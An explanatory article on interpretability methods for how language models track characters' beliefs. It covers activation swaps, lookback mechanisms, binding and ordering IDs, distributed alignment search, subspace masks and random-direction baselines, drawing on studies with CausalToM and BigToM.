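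Steele and colleagues used unfinished sentences because base models can continue them naturally. But on the belief-against-reality items, the base models tended to repeat the latest colour instead of the real one. The researchers then used a few-shot prompt, which puts some solved examples before the test item, and the 14B base model answered 98% of the belief questions and all of the reality questions correctly.

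Few-shot examples can also teach a model a new shortcut, such as copying whatever colour follows "believes". To prevent this, the examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test items. The 3B model still learned a strategy from them that depended on clause order, and its accuracy on the belief questions fell.

Instruction tuning helped most on second-order beliefs, where it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.09 to 0.94. Solved examples raised the score of its base model only to 0.11. But the 7B and 14B base models both scored 1.00 when the prompt included a scaffold, a set of reasoning steps that covered first what Ben believes and then what Anna thinks he believes. A shorter scaffold that gave the two steps but no rule for choosing the answer worked almost as well. The base models can evidently use the relevant information when the prompt breaks the problem down, but these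 results do not show that they could break it down themselves.

In these second-order items, the correct answer always matches Ben's own belief, so a model that ignored Anna completely would still get it right. Steele and colleagues also wrote deception stories in which the two differ, but they tested only the 14B base model on them.

A second version of the task, in which someone moves an object, showed that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose its answers mostly by position, which the colour version alone had not revealed. Llama had scored 0.88 on the colour version but scored between 0.57 and 0.65 on this one, with an order gap of 0.6 to 0.7. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.97, with an order gap of only 0.07.

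### What keeping only correct answers does to a claim

Experimenters have good reason to discard pairs that the network gets wrong, because if the network and the causal model already disagree without a swap, a mismatch after the swap is hard to interpret. But the conclusion then applies only to how the network works when it answers correctly.

How much it narrows depends on the model's accuracy. If errors on the two texts in a pair are independent, a model with 92% accuracy would answer both correctly in about 85% of pairs, but a model with 72% accuracy would do so in only 52%. The threshold also limits which models researchers can study. The three that passed on CausalToM are all instruction-tuned, so the results do not show how base models or small models handle the same stories. Passing can also depend on which items are in the sample. The 7B Qwen models met Steele and colleagues' accuracy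 requirements on only one of five samples, while the 14B model met them on all five, so it became their main Qwen model.

Filtering out the items a model gets wrong can also undo balancing. A model that always names the last colour mentioned gets half of the derived-belief items right, and the correct colour comes last in all of them. Once the experimenter discards the other half, the model's accuracy is 100% and the remaining items can't distinguish belief tracking from recency. For Qwen2.5-3B, about 58% of the remaining items would have the correct colour last. Researchers can guard against this by measuring the order gap before filtering and keeping equal numbers of items in each order.

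A correct answer also does not guarantee that the model has understood the whole situation. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, give the example of Alice, who moves a ball from a box to a basket while Bob is away. A model can correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. When they asked models to list all the relevant beliefs in a story, the best model scored about 62% on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect beliefs. Listing beliefs is a different task from answering one question, so a poor list does not show that the model guessed the answer. But if a swapping experiment keeps stories because the model answered one question correctly, it can support a claim only about the belief in that question.

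Sometimes the filter rules out a whole experiment. Prakash and colleagues tested three models on stories with three characters. All three models could answer the questions when no character saw another's actions, but none could do so consistently once the stories included visibility sentences, so the researchers ran no swaps on those stories.

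## Swapping whole activations to trace a character's belief

Once the pairs are ready, the experimenter must choose where to swap. Llama-3-70B-Instruct has 80 layers and a vector for every token at each layer, so there are many candidates. Experimenters usually start coarsely by replacing the whole vector at one place, recording the answer, and moving on to the next place. Prakash and colleagues used such swaps to follow information about a character's belief from the names in a story to the model's answer.

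### Sweeping layers and tokens

The experimenter picks a token or group of tokens and repeats the swap at every layer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct has 80 layers, so testing one token on 80 pairs takes 6,400 altered runs. Interchange intervention accuracy usually rises at some layer and may fall again later.

The rise shows where the token starts to hold the information in a form that later layers use. The fall, which is easier to misread, usually means that other tokens have already copied the information, so changing it at the original token comes too late, even though that token may still hold it. A range such as layers 20 to 34 therefore marks where the token holds the information and other tokens have not yet copied it.

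Prakash and colleagues first traced roughly how information moves through the model. They replaced a character's name, an object or a drink in the original story, which changed the answer, and then copied in the removed word's activations from the counterfactual run. Information about the character and the object passed from the story to the final token of the prompt. In later layers, information directly from the drink's token replaced it. This experiment doesn't show what the information is. For example, the vector at Bob's name could carry the name itself or his ordering ID. To tell which, the researchers needed story pairs for which the two possibilities predict different answers.

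### A reference, then a word

In the earlier example pair, Bob and his beer come first in the original text, followed by Carla, whose cup holds coffee. In the counterfactual text, Carla comes first and her cup holds tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the final token, the colon after "Answer", from the counterfactual run into the original run. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from coffee to tea in all 80 pairs, while copying it between layers 34 and 52 consistently changed the answer to beer.

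The change to tea was almost certain in advance. A transformer computes its next word from the last vector at the final token and nothing else. If $T$ is the final token and $L$ the last layer, then:

$$\text{answer} = \mathrm{out}\big(r_T^{(L)}\big)$$

Copying in the counterfactual run's $r_T^{(L)}$ must reproduce that run's answer, and the researchers had kept only texts that the model answered correctly. A swap at the last layer would therefore score 100% even if the model had found "tea" by a shortcut. A few layers earlier, the network could in principle still retrieve "coffee" from the original story, but it has little computation left to do so. The useful part of this result is the layer where the effect begins, about layer 56, before which the final token does not yet hold the word.

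The architecture does not guarantee the answer "beer", which is wrong for both texts. The copied vector must contain something like "the first drink", which the later layers resolve in the original story. The final token holds this reference up to layer 52 and the word itself from layer 56, so the answer lookback, which turns the reference into the word, probably happens between those layers.

### What the drink tokens store

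According to the causal model, the reference comes from the binding lookback, in which the pointer from the question matches an address stored, with the drink's ordering ID, at the drink's token. In a transformer, an attention head would do the matching:

$$q_T \cdot k_s = (W_Q\, r_T) \cdot (W_K\, r_s)$$

Here $s$ is the drink's token, and the head uses the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to compute queries and keys. The pointer is part of $r_T$ and the address is part of $r_s$. They can be different vectors, as long as the matrices turn them into a query and a key with a large dot product.

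To test whether the drink tokens hold the address and payload, Prakash and colleagues used a counterfactual text with the same characters, objects and drinks but with the two story sentences in reverse order. They replaced the vector at "beer" in the original with the vector at "beer" in the counterfactual, where it was the second drink, and did the same for "coffee", which was the first drink in the counterfactual.

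Each drink keeps its own word in this swap, so if the vectors held only the words, the answer would stay "coffee". If they also hold ordering IDs, the swap moves the address (character 2, object 2) to "beer". The question about Carla and the cup still produces a pointer to that address, so the answer should become "beer". This effect was strongest between layers 33 and 38.

The upper limit is harder to explain. The answer lookback also relies on an ordering ID stored at the drink's token. A swap at layer 45, for example, would still label beer as the second drink, and by then the final token holds a reference to the second drink. On a simple reading of the causal model, the answer should therefore still be beer well past layer 38. The result supports the binding step but leaves some doubt about the exact form of the address the answer step uses.

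### Names, objects and the need for freezing

The ordering IDs at the drink tokens must originate at the names and objects. Swapping the vectors there gives Carla and the cup the IDs for "first" and Bob and the bottle the IDs for "second". If the hypothesis is right, this swap should not change the network's answer, because the network uses the IDs at the names and objects to build both the address in the story and the pointer in the question. Both change in the same way, so they still match.

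The solution is to freeze the drink tokens. The experimenter saves their vectors from the unaltered original run and keeps them fixed during the swap, so that only the pointer changes, not the addresses.

| Intervention | Pointer from the question | Address at "beer" | Address at "coffee" | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | Coffee |
| Swap names and objects | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | Coffee |
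| Swap names and objects, freeze drinks | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | Beer |

Prakash and colleagues found the predicted change to beer between layers 20 and 34 when they froze the drink tokens. Without freezing, few answers changed to beer. Neither result would be convincing alone, because a swap with little effect could have missed the relevant activations, and freezing puts the network into a state that no ordinary text produces, with codes at the names that contradict the addresses at the drinks. Together, the results fit the idea that the network copies one source to two places.

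Feng and Steinhardt had already used freezing for a related reason in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). They wanted to know what each token's activations stored, so they stopped a swap at one token from changing the activations at later tokens.

The names come before the drinks, so their vectors cannot contain the drinks. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that an earlier token can still help in retrieval by holding an address that a later token associates with a value. A probe's failure to find the drink at Carla's name therefore does not show that the name is not used to retrieve it.

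In these experiments, character and object moved together, so a single code for "second of everything" could explain the results. Prakash and colleagues separated the two with questions whose answer is "unknown", such as what Bob believes the cup contains. The pointer is then (character 1, object 2), which matches neither drink. Swapping only the characters' codes, with the rest frozen, should change the pointer to (character 2, object 2) and produce the drink in the cup. Similar swaps isolated the object's code, and others changed the codes at the character and object names in the question. These tests matter most for belief because they show whether the character makes a separate contribution, whereas a network that tracked only what is in each container would not need to use the character.

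The swaps in the question also helped show how the pointer reaches the final token. It goes through the names of the character and object in the question and arrives by layer 34. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar route in gemma-2-2b-it with attention knockout, which prevents one token from attending to another. They used simple texts about objects in boxes. Blocking the final token from attending to the object named in the question in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. Also blocking its attention to the token after the object reduced accuracy to 8%, probably because that token had copied some of the information.

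### When one character can see the other

In the stories so far, neither character could see what the other did. When a story includes a visibility sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model has to add what Carla did to what it retrieves for Bob.

Prakash and colleagues paired an original text in which the character cannot see the other's action with a counterfactual text, a different story, in which the character can. A successful swap should change "unknown" to the drink that the character would have seen. They tried three versions:

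- Swapping all the tokens of the visibility sentences worked between layers 10 and 23.
- Swapping the tokens of the question and answer prompt worked after layer 31.
- Swapping both groups together worked from layer 10 onwards.

Between layers 24 and 31, swapping either group alone was not enough. Prakash and colleagues explain this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. They propose that the network creates a visibility ID, which represents the relation between the two characters, at the visibility sentence. One copy stays there as an address, and another moves to the later tokens as a pointer. After layer 23, swapping only the visibility sentence changes the address but not the pointer, and swapping only the later tokens does the reverse. Either way, the two no longer match, so the network cannot retrieve the payload. By layer 31 the payload has reached the later tokens, and swapping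 those tokens is enough.

The gap fits this account well but does not prove it. The network might instead move the information to the later tokens in several stages between layers 24 and 31. Either swap alone would then transfer only some of it, and both could fail. The success of the combined swap does not distinguish the two explanations, because information from the visibility sentences can only be at those tokens or later ones, and replacing all of them should work under almost any mechanism.

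A more direct test would intervene on the queries and keys, since the lookback hypothesis is about how they match. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) develops an analysis of queries and keys and relates it to how models bind items in a text. Steele and colleagues likewise say that a test on queries and keys is needed before anyone can conclude that their router, which selects the frame of a question, is the pointer in a lookback.

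### What the visibility lookback retrieves

The contents of the visibility lookback's payload are also unclear. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the payload is the ordering ID of the observed character. If Bob can see Carla, the network would fetch Carla's ID, "character 2", and use it to find the drink she poured.

Their evidence comes from attention knockout. They blocked the second visibility sentence from attending to the first visibility sentence, to the second story sentence (which describes what the observed character did), or to both. They then restored the connection one layer at a time to see where it mattered. All three versions of the knockout lowered the success rate of the swap.

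Prakash and colleagues attribute the drop up to about layer 15 to the network fetching the characters' ordering IDs. The visibility sentence names both characters, and the network has to fetch their IDs before it can do anything with them. But the success rate stayed low in later layers, especially with both sentences blocked, so the visibility sentence seems to depend on more from the earlier text than these IDs.

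That finding narrows down where the information comes from, but not what it is. The second story sentence contains Carla, the cup and the coffee, and the network could be fetching a code for any of them. Stories with two characters also cannot distinguish "add what Carla knows" from a cruder instruction such as "add what the other character knows". Adding a third character whom Bob cannot see would help, but none of the models Prakash and colleagues tried could reliably answer questions about such stories. They describe the payload's content as undetermined.

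### Repeating the experiments on BigToM

No CausalToM character holds a false belief, so Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, where characters do. In the story about Noor's pitcher, the answer to the question about her belief is "almond milk" if she sees her coworker replace the oat milk.

Researchers copied the final token's vector from an unrelated story into Noor's. The correct answer in the unrelated story was "thrilling plot", the first of its two possible states. The causal model predicts that the swap will make Noor's story produce its own first state, "oat milk". Swaps between layers 33 and 51 did this. The unrelated story was not about Noor or milk, so the copied vector must have carried something abstract. From layer 59 onward, the same swap produced "thrilling plot".

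The layers for Llama-3-70B-Instruct were broadly similar in the two datasets:

| Activations swapped | Effect of the swap | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token | Selects the other state in the original story | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Final token | Inserts the counterfactual answer | After 56 | After 59 |
| Visibility sentence | Changes what the character knows | 10–23 | Up to 17 |
| Question and later tokens | Changes what the character knows | After 31 | After 26 |
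| Both of these groups | Changes what the character knows | From 10 | All layers |

Another experiment gave the model a question from a different story, so it answered "unknown". Copying in the vector at the character's name between layers 9 and 28, from a run where the question fit the story, restored an answer.

Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They could not reproduce the swaps at the drink tokens, because BigToM's stories do not allow the necessary changes. The "oat milk" result is also ambiguous, because the copied vector could encode "the old state" rather than "the first state mentioned". In stories like Noor's, the first state mentioned is also the state before the change, and it is the right answer when the character misses the change. A story that described the new state first would distinguish these two explanations.

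Prakash and colleagues also found that the ordering ID of the answer occupied significantly different subspaces in CausalToM and BigToM. The model appears to use the same kind of code in both datasets, but a direction found in one may not work in the other.

### Results for other models

Prakash and colleagues also ran the CausalToM experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, with 80 pairs per experiment. These included the swaps at the final token, the drink tokens and the names, with and without freezing, and the visibility swaps. They conclude that both models use the same mechanism as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so it occurs in two model families and across a nearly thirtyfold range of sizes.

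For these two models, they swapped only whole vectors because searching for subspaces would have taken too much computing power. A whole vector carries everything the network has stored at a token, so the results show where swaps have the predicted effects but not whether a small part of the vector is responsible.

### Binding IDs and ordering IDs

The lookback account builds on research into the more general question of how language models keep track of which things go together. Feng and Steinhardt studied short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France.

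They proposed that the model attaches the same label, a binding ID, to both members of a pair, and that it does so by simple addition. If $e$ is a name, $a$ a country and $k$ the number of the pair, the activations would be:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The $f$ terms represent the name or country itself, and the $b$ terms represent the binding ID. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second binding IDs by averaging over 500 samples, which cancels out the particular names and countries. They then used this difference to exchange the two IDs in LLaMA-30B.

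Exchanging the IDs of the two countries should reverse the answers, and so should exchanging the IDs of the two names. Doing both should restore the original pairs. The results matched these predictions. Accuracy on the original pairs was at least 99% without intervention, at most 3% after either exchange, and at least 97% after both. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The restored accuracy is especially good evidence, because two interventions that merely damaged the network would probably not cancel out.

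Binding IDs also carried over between tasks. In texts with three names and countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the binding IDs with ones estimated from other tasks. IDs from texts about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy and IDs from texts about fruit gave 80%, compared with 88% for IDs from the original task and 33% for chance. CausalToM and BigToM, by contrast, had separate subspaces, but they differ from each other much more than these tasks do. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism instead of binding IDs.

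Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, concluded that the labels mainly encode order. Their texts listed seven objects in seven boxes. One text began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the activations at the box named in the question. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction tracked the box's position in the list.

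Moving the activation for Box Z along this direction changed the model's answer about the box's contents. One step changed the answer from coffee to stone, and two steps changed it to map. But the control was imprecise. In this example, three steps gave map again and four gave string, so the answer was never coat, the fourth item in the list.

An item's order in a list usually correlates with its position in the text, so Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of different lengths before the list to separate the two. The direction still tracked order and had almost no correlation with token position. They then rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes appeared in the same order but no object was in any box. The order codes were nearly as strong as before. A model evidently assigns these codes whether or not two things are related, so finding one at a character's name is not evidence that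 the model has recorded a belief. The drink tokens combine the codes of a character and an object into an address, and this finding is more relevant to belief.

### Do order codes work for longer lists?

A story with two characters is an unusually easy case for a code based on order, because every character is either first or last. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three characters who could not see one another, but they did not test longer stories.

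Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of 3 to 20 groups and found that order reliably explained the model's answers for the first and last groups at every length, but became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. When a swap pointed to a group in the middle, the model often chose one of its neighbours instead. The pattern on long lists was similar across nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Li and colleagues confirmed it in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct with sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", which closely resemble CausalToM's.

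Models make up for this with two other kinds of pointer, one that carries the name in the question and one that points directly to the answer word. How much a model relies on each depends on where the answer comes in its group. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" comes after "Tim" and can store a copy of the name, so the model can use the name to find "tea" when asked about Tim. Because "Tim" comes before "tea", it cannot store a copy of "tea", so to answer "Who loves tea?" the model has to get a pointer to "Tim" at an earlier stage.

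Knockout experiments in gemma-2-2b-it support this explanation. When the answer came first in its group, blocking the item in the question from attending to its earlier mention cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came later and the model could search by name, blocking attention to all the items in the list still left accuracy at 90%.

In CausalToM the drink always comes last, which favours searching by name. If models treat beliefs like other lists, adding more characters should weaken the most striking result from the two-character stories. For characters in the middle, a swap at the final token would produce "beer" less often and "coffee" more often, because the model would use the name "Carla" to find her own drink.

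Ordinary stories also have much more text between the relevant facts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, and their account held up well at first. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, order information almost disappeared for most of the first half of the list, and searching by name also became weaker. Order codes are therefore a well-supported explanation of how models answer questions about very short stories, but probably only part of the explanation for longer ones.

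### Evidence from later studies

Steele and colleagues tested whether beliefs depend on visibility in the way the lookback account implies. Changing whom a character saw changed the model's answer in 99% of cases when the model had to infer the belief from what the character saw, but had almost no effect when the text stated the belief outright. This fits the idea that the model uses visibility information only when it has to infer the belief. But the test altered the text rather than the activations, so it does not show that a lookback is responsible.

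*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) looks for the attention heads that do the retrieval in a task where the links between items change during the text. Keeping only 38 of the model's 672 heads intact gave 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. The task does not involve belief, but the result shows that a small part of a network can do most of this kind of retrieval.

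*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on harder questions, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. Many existing questions of this kind are easier than they look, because one event that everybody saw can determine the answer at every level. The paper introduces questions in which a different event determines the answer at each level. Average accuracy across four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 73.5% for one level of belief to 20.0% for four.

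They also used activation swaps and attention blocking to study errors in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. When the models answered incorrectly, they had often retrieved the evidence for a shorter chain of beliefs. For instance, when asked what Amy thinks Ben thinks, a model might retrieve the event that determines what Amy herself thinks. Retrieval therefore seems to matter in newer models too, and a model can retrieve evidence for the wrong belief even when the right information is in the text.

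## Narrowing the search to a subspace

Swapping the whole residual-stream vector cannot show which variable changed the answer. In the stories Prakash and colleagues used, the vector at the final token could hold the pointer from the question, the drink's ordering ID and information about the answer's format at once, and the swap replaces all of them. Researchers therefore look for a subspace that produces the predicted effect when it alone is swapped.

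### Swapping part of a vector

The experimenter splits each vector into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. The new vector combines the inside part from the counterfactual run with the outside part from the original run:

$$h_{\text{new}} = P\,h_c + (I - P)\,h_o$$

The vectors $h_o$ and $h_c$ come from the original and counterfactual runs at the same token and layer. The projection matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace, and $I - P$ keeps the rest.

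Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let $h_o = (2, 1)$ and $h_c = (0, 3)$, and let the subspace be the single direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. Then:

$$P = uu^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$P h_c = (1.44,\ 1.92), \qquad (I-P)h_o = (0.8,\ -0.6), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = (2.24,\ 1.32)$$

The original vector has a component of 2.0 along $u$, and the counterfactual vector has 2.4. The new vector takes the counterfactual's 2.4 along $u$ but keeps the original's component of 1.0 along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$. Swapping the whole vector would have changed the perpendicular component to −1.8.

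The swap altered only one quantity, but both entries of the vector changed. Similarly, a network need not store each variable in its own neuron (a single entry of the vector). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that returns true only if both of its inputs are true. The network has two neurons, whose values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it returns true if the neurons sum to more than 1.8.

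Suppose the original inputs are false and true, which gives neuron values of (−0.34, 0.94), and the counterfactual inputs are both true, which gives (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first input's value from the counterfactual run should make the answer true. But copying the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer stays false. Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the answer becomes true. An experimenter who swapped one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent its first input separately.

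### Learning the directions

In a large network, nobody knows the right directions in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns them from pairs of texts:

1. Choose a variable of the causal model, a token, a layer and the number of directions $k$, called the rank.
2. Build pairs of texts and use the causal model to work out the predicted answer $y^*$ for each pair.
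3. Start with a random matrix $R$ whose $k$ columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The projection is $P = RR^\top$.
4. Run the network on both texts, swap the subspace into the original run and let the remaining layers finish.
5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent so that the predicted answer becomes more probable, keeping its columns at right angles. The network's own weights stay frozen.
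6. After many such steps, measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.
7. Repeat the search for other layers, tokens and ranks.

If $p_R(y^* \mid o, c)$ is the probability that the altered network gives to the predicted answer, the quantity that step 5 reduces is:

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(o,c)} \log p_R(y^* \mid o, c)$$

The network is frozen, so training changes only which part of the vector the experimenter swaps and cannot teach the network a new way to answer. The columns of $R$ have no individual meaning, since any perpendicular directions that span the same subspace give the same $P$ and the same swap.

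Training is short. Steele and colleagues used about 150 steps of 16 items each. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) learned a single direction at each layer and position with 100 steps of four pairs, then tested it on 100 new pairs. A rank-4 subspace of a 4,096-dimensional vector requires fitting 16,384 numbers, and a few hundred pairs may not be enough to determine them, so testing on new pairs is essential.

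Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects, the same task as in their hand-built example. They hypothesized that the network works out whether each pair matches before combining the results. In the first of three layers, which had 16 neurons, DAS scored 0.88 with one direction, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. DAS scored about 0.5, which is chance, for the rival hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object. These scores come from the training pairs, so they are weaker evidence than held-out scores, but the contrast between the hypotheses is large.

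A subspace can score perfectly for a different reason than the one the experimenter had in mind. In another experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether a man in a taxi must be in a car. DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word ("taxi") implies the second ("car"). Geiger and colleagues then searched inside that subspace and found that they could swap the identity of a word with 97% to 98% accuracy. The subspace mostly held the identities of the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. Similarly, a subspace that seems to represent a character's belief might hold only the information needed to work it out.

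### Learning the size as well

Plain DAS needs a separate search for each rank, which could mean 1,024 searches for a 1,024-dimensional vector. Boundless DAS, introduced by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) in *Interpretability at Scale*, learns the subspace's size along with its directions. It rotates the whole vector and learns a boundary $b$, so that rotated dimension $i$ is swapped with a weight of about $\mathrm{sigmoid}((b-i)/\beta)$. At first $\beta$ is large and the boundary is blurred, which lets gradient descent move it. As $\beta$ shrinks, the weights approach 0 or 1, and the experimenter rounds them at test time. Wu and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, using a task that required it to determine whether a price lay between two limits. Hypotheses in which the model checks the price against one or both limits scored at least 0.85, the model's own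 accuracy on the task. Two hypotheses based on the midpoint or the whole interval peaked at about 0.72. The method required training a rotation matrix with 16.8 million entries.

High scores for several variables do not show that each has its own subspace. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used Boundless DAS on texts in which a technician goes by "they" and a customer by "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. The model might retrieve the technician's own pronoun, repeat the latest one, or fall back on the stereotype "he". The researchers found a subspace for each mechanism, then froze each subspace and tested it on data designed for the others. The subspaces for the technician's pronoun and the stereotype behaved much alike, while the one for the latest pronoun was distinct.

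### Selecting from a fixed set of directions

Prakash and colleagues used a more restricted search based on a learned mask (also called desiderata-based component masking). They first ran the model on 500 texts and saved the activations at the chosen token and layer. They then used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular components, to find up to 500 directions that together account for the saved activations. They trained the mask only to select which of these directions to swap.

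The mask $m$ has one entry between 0 and 1 for each direction. If $V$ is the matrix of singular vectors, the masked matrix is $V_m = V\,\mathrm{diag}(m)$ and the projection is $P = V_m V_m^\top$, which goes into the same swap formula as before. Training reduces this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -\,\mathrm{logit}(y^*) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The logit is the model's raw score for the predicted answer. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes entries towards 0 unless swapping their directions helps enough. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller subspace. The researchers trained each mask on 80 pairs for one pass in batches of four, and used another 80 pairs for validation. After each update, they clipped the entries to the range from 0 to 1. At test time they rounded every entry to 0 or 1, so that each direction was either swapped completely or left alone.

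Fitting 500 numbers leaves less room for overfitting than fitting thousands. The mask also stays within the directions found in real activations, which gives some protection against the false positives that an unrestricted search can produce. However, it cannot rotate those directions. If the singular vectors in the two-dimensional example were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the mask could swap the first entry, the second, both or neither. To include the direction (0.6, 0.8), it would have to swap both entries, and so the whole vector.

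| Method | What it can select | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-vector swap | Everything at one token and layer | Cannot separate variables stored there together |
| Mask on neurons | Any set of neurons | Must take in whole neurons, even if several variables share them |
| Mask on singular vectors | Any set of these fixed directions | Must take in whole directions, even if several variables share them |
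| DAS | Any linear subspace of the chosen rank | Can overfit, and needs a separate search for each rank |
| Boundless DAS | Any linear subspace, with the size learned | Has far more numbers to fit, and can stop at a poor solution |

The methods in the table, as these studies used them, examine one place at a time and assume that the variable lies in a linear subspace. All of them could miss a variable that the network spreads over several tokens or stores in a non-linear form.

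When Prakash and colleagues swapped only the selected subspaces at the final token, they got "beer" and "tea" at the same layers as when they swapped whole vectors, so part of the vector was enough to produce these answers. But the search rewards any subspace that produces the predicted answer, so it cannot separate two variables that predict the same answer on every training pair. The drink's ordering ID and the pointer from the question are two such variables here.

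### Choosing the rank and measuring the floor

Steele and colleagues tested how many directions they needed to swap in Qwen2.5-3B. Their texts gave an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They swapped a subspace at the object's name in layer 34 and counted how often the model then gave the painting's colour. They tried DAS, a random direction, and the average difference between the two kinds of text.

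| Directions swapped | Score on held-out items | Share of the possible gain over the random direction |
|---|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.583 | 0 |
| Difference of means | 0.583 | 0 |
| DAS, rank 1 | 0.883 | 0.72 |
| DAS, rank 2 | 0.967 | 0.92 |
| DAS, rank 4 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The last column is $(\text{score} - 0.583)/(1 - 0.583)$. Ranks 8 and 16 also scored 1.000, so there is no reason to go beyond rank 4 here. All the scores are consistent with a test set of 60 items, and if that was its size, ranks 2 and 4 differ by only two items. In three further runs with 200 held-out items each, a single learned direction averaged 0.96 (range 0.88 to 1.00). One direction also reached 1.00 in Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, but Steele and colleagues ran those tests only once.

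The random-subspace floor is the score for a random subspace of the same size. The difference of means did no better than a random direction, though its score would suggest that it worked more than half the time if the floor were zero. Steele and colleagues attribute the high floor to leakage, meaning that a full-strength swap lets some of the painting's colour through along any direction.

Leakage may not be the whole explanation. Vectors in Qwen2.5-3B have 2,048 dimensions, and swapping one random direction typically moves a vector by only $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or about 2%, of the distance between the original and counterfactual vectors. Such a small change seems unlikely to reverse more than half of the answers. The model may already have favoured the painting's colour on many items, so even a swap that did nothing would score well on those. Measuring the score without any swap would help distinguish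 these explanations.

A floor above zero is common when there are only a few plausible answers. In Wu and colleagues' price task, the answer was always yes or no, and random rotations scored about 0.50 for two of the hypotheses and 0.60 for the other two. They attribute the difference to how often each hypothesis predicts a change in the answer. The floor also depends on the experiment, not just the size of the subspace. In another of Steele and colleagues' experiments, random subspaces of rank 8 scored only 0.28 to 0.38, well below the score of the single random direction in the table. Experimenters need to measure the floor for each combination of texts, token, layer and rank.

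Comparisons with random directions also need more than one random draw. When Steele and colleagues steered the same model by adding a direction to its activations, three random directions at one layer scored from 0.02 to 0.57 under identical conditions. Their difference-of-means direction scored 0.48, so a single random draw could have made it look either highly effective or worse than random. They then tried 20 random directions, which scored between 0.16 and 0.58 and averaged 0.40, so 0.48 was unremarkable. They tuned the steering strength for each random direction as they did for the real one, since tuning only the real one would have favoured it. It also took several draws to show that random directions varied less in the swapping experiments, where the floor stayed between 0.53 and 0.58 across three runs.

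Even with 20 draws, the comparison is limited because DAS was trained and the random subspaces were not. Beating them shows that the learned directions are special in some way, but not that they represent the intended variable. Boguraev and colleagues added a stricter check for grammar. After learning a direction that switches the verb between "is" and "are", they tested whether it also switched between unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run", in the same context. The effects on these control words were consistently smaller.

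### How the methods compare on benchmarks

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests these methods on common tasks. One of its variables closely resembles the ordering ID in the belief stories. A typical prompt contains a statement that a box is brown, a question about the box's colour and a list of four colours labelled A to D. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves the letter at that position. The counterfactual text changes both the position and the letters. Swapping in the counterfactual position should therefore produce the letter at that position in the original list, while swapping in the counterfactual answer should produce the counterfactual letter, the same contrast as between "beer" and "tea".

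The table shows percentage accuracy for the position variable, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The science questions have the same format but come from school tests.

| Method | Colour questions, Gemma-2 2B | Colour questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Science questions, Gemma-2 2B | Science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |
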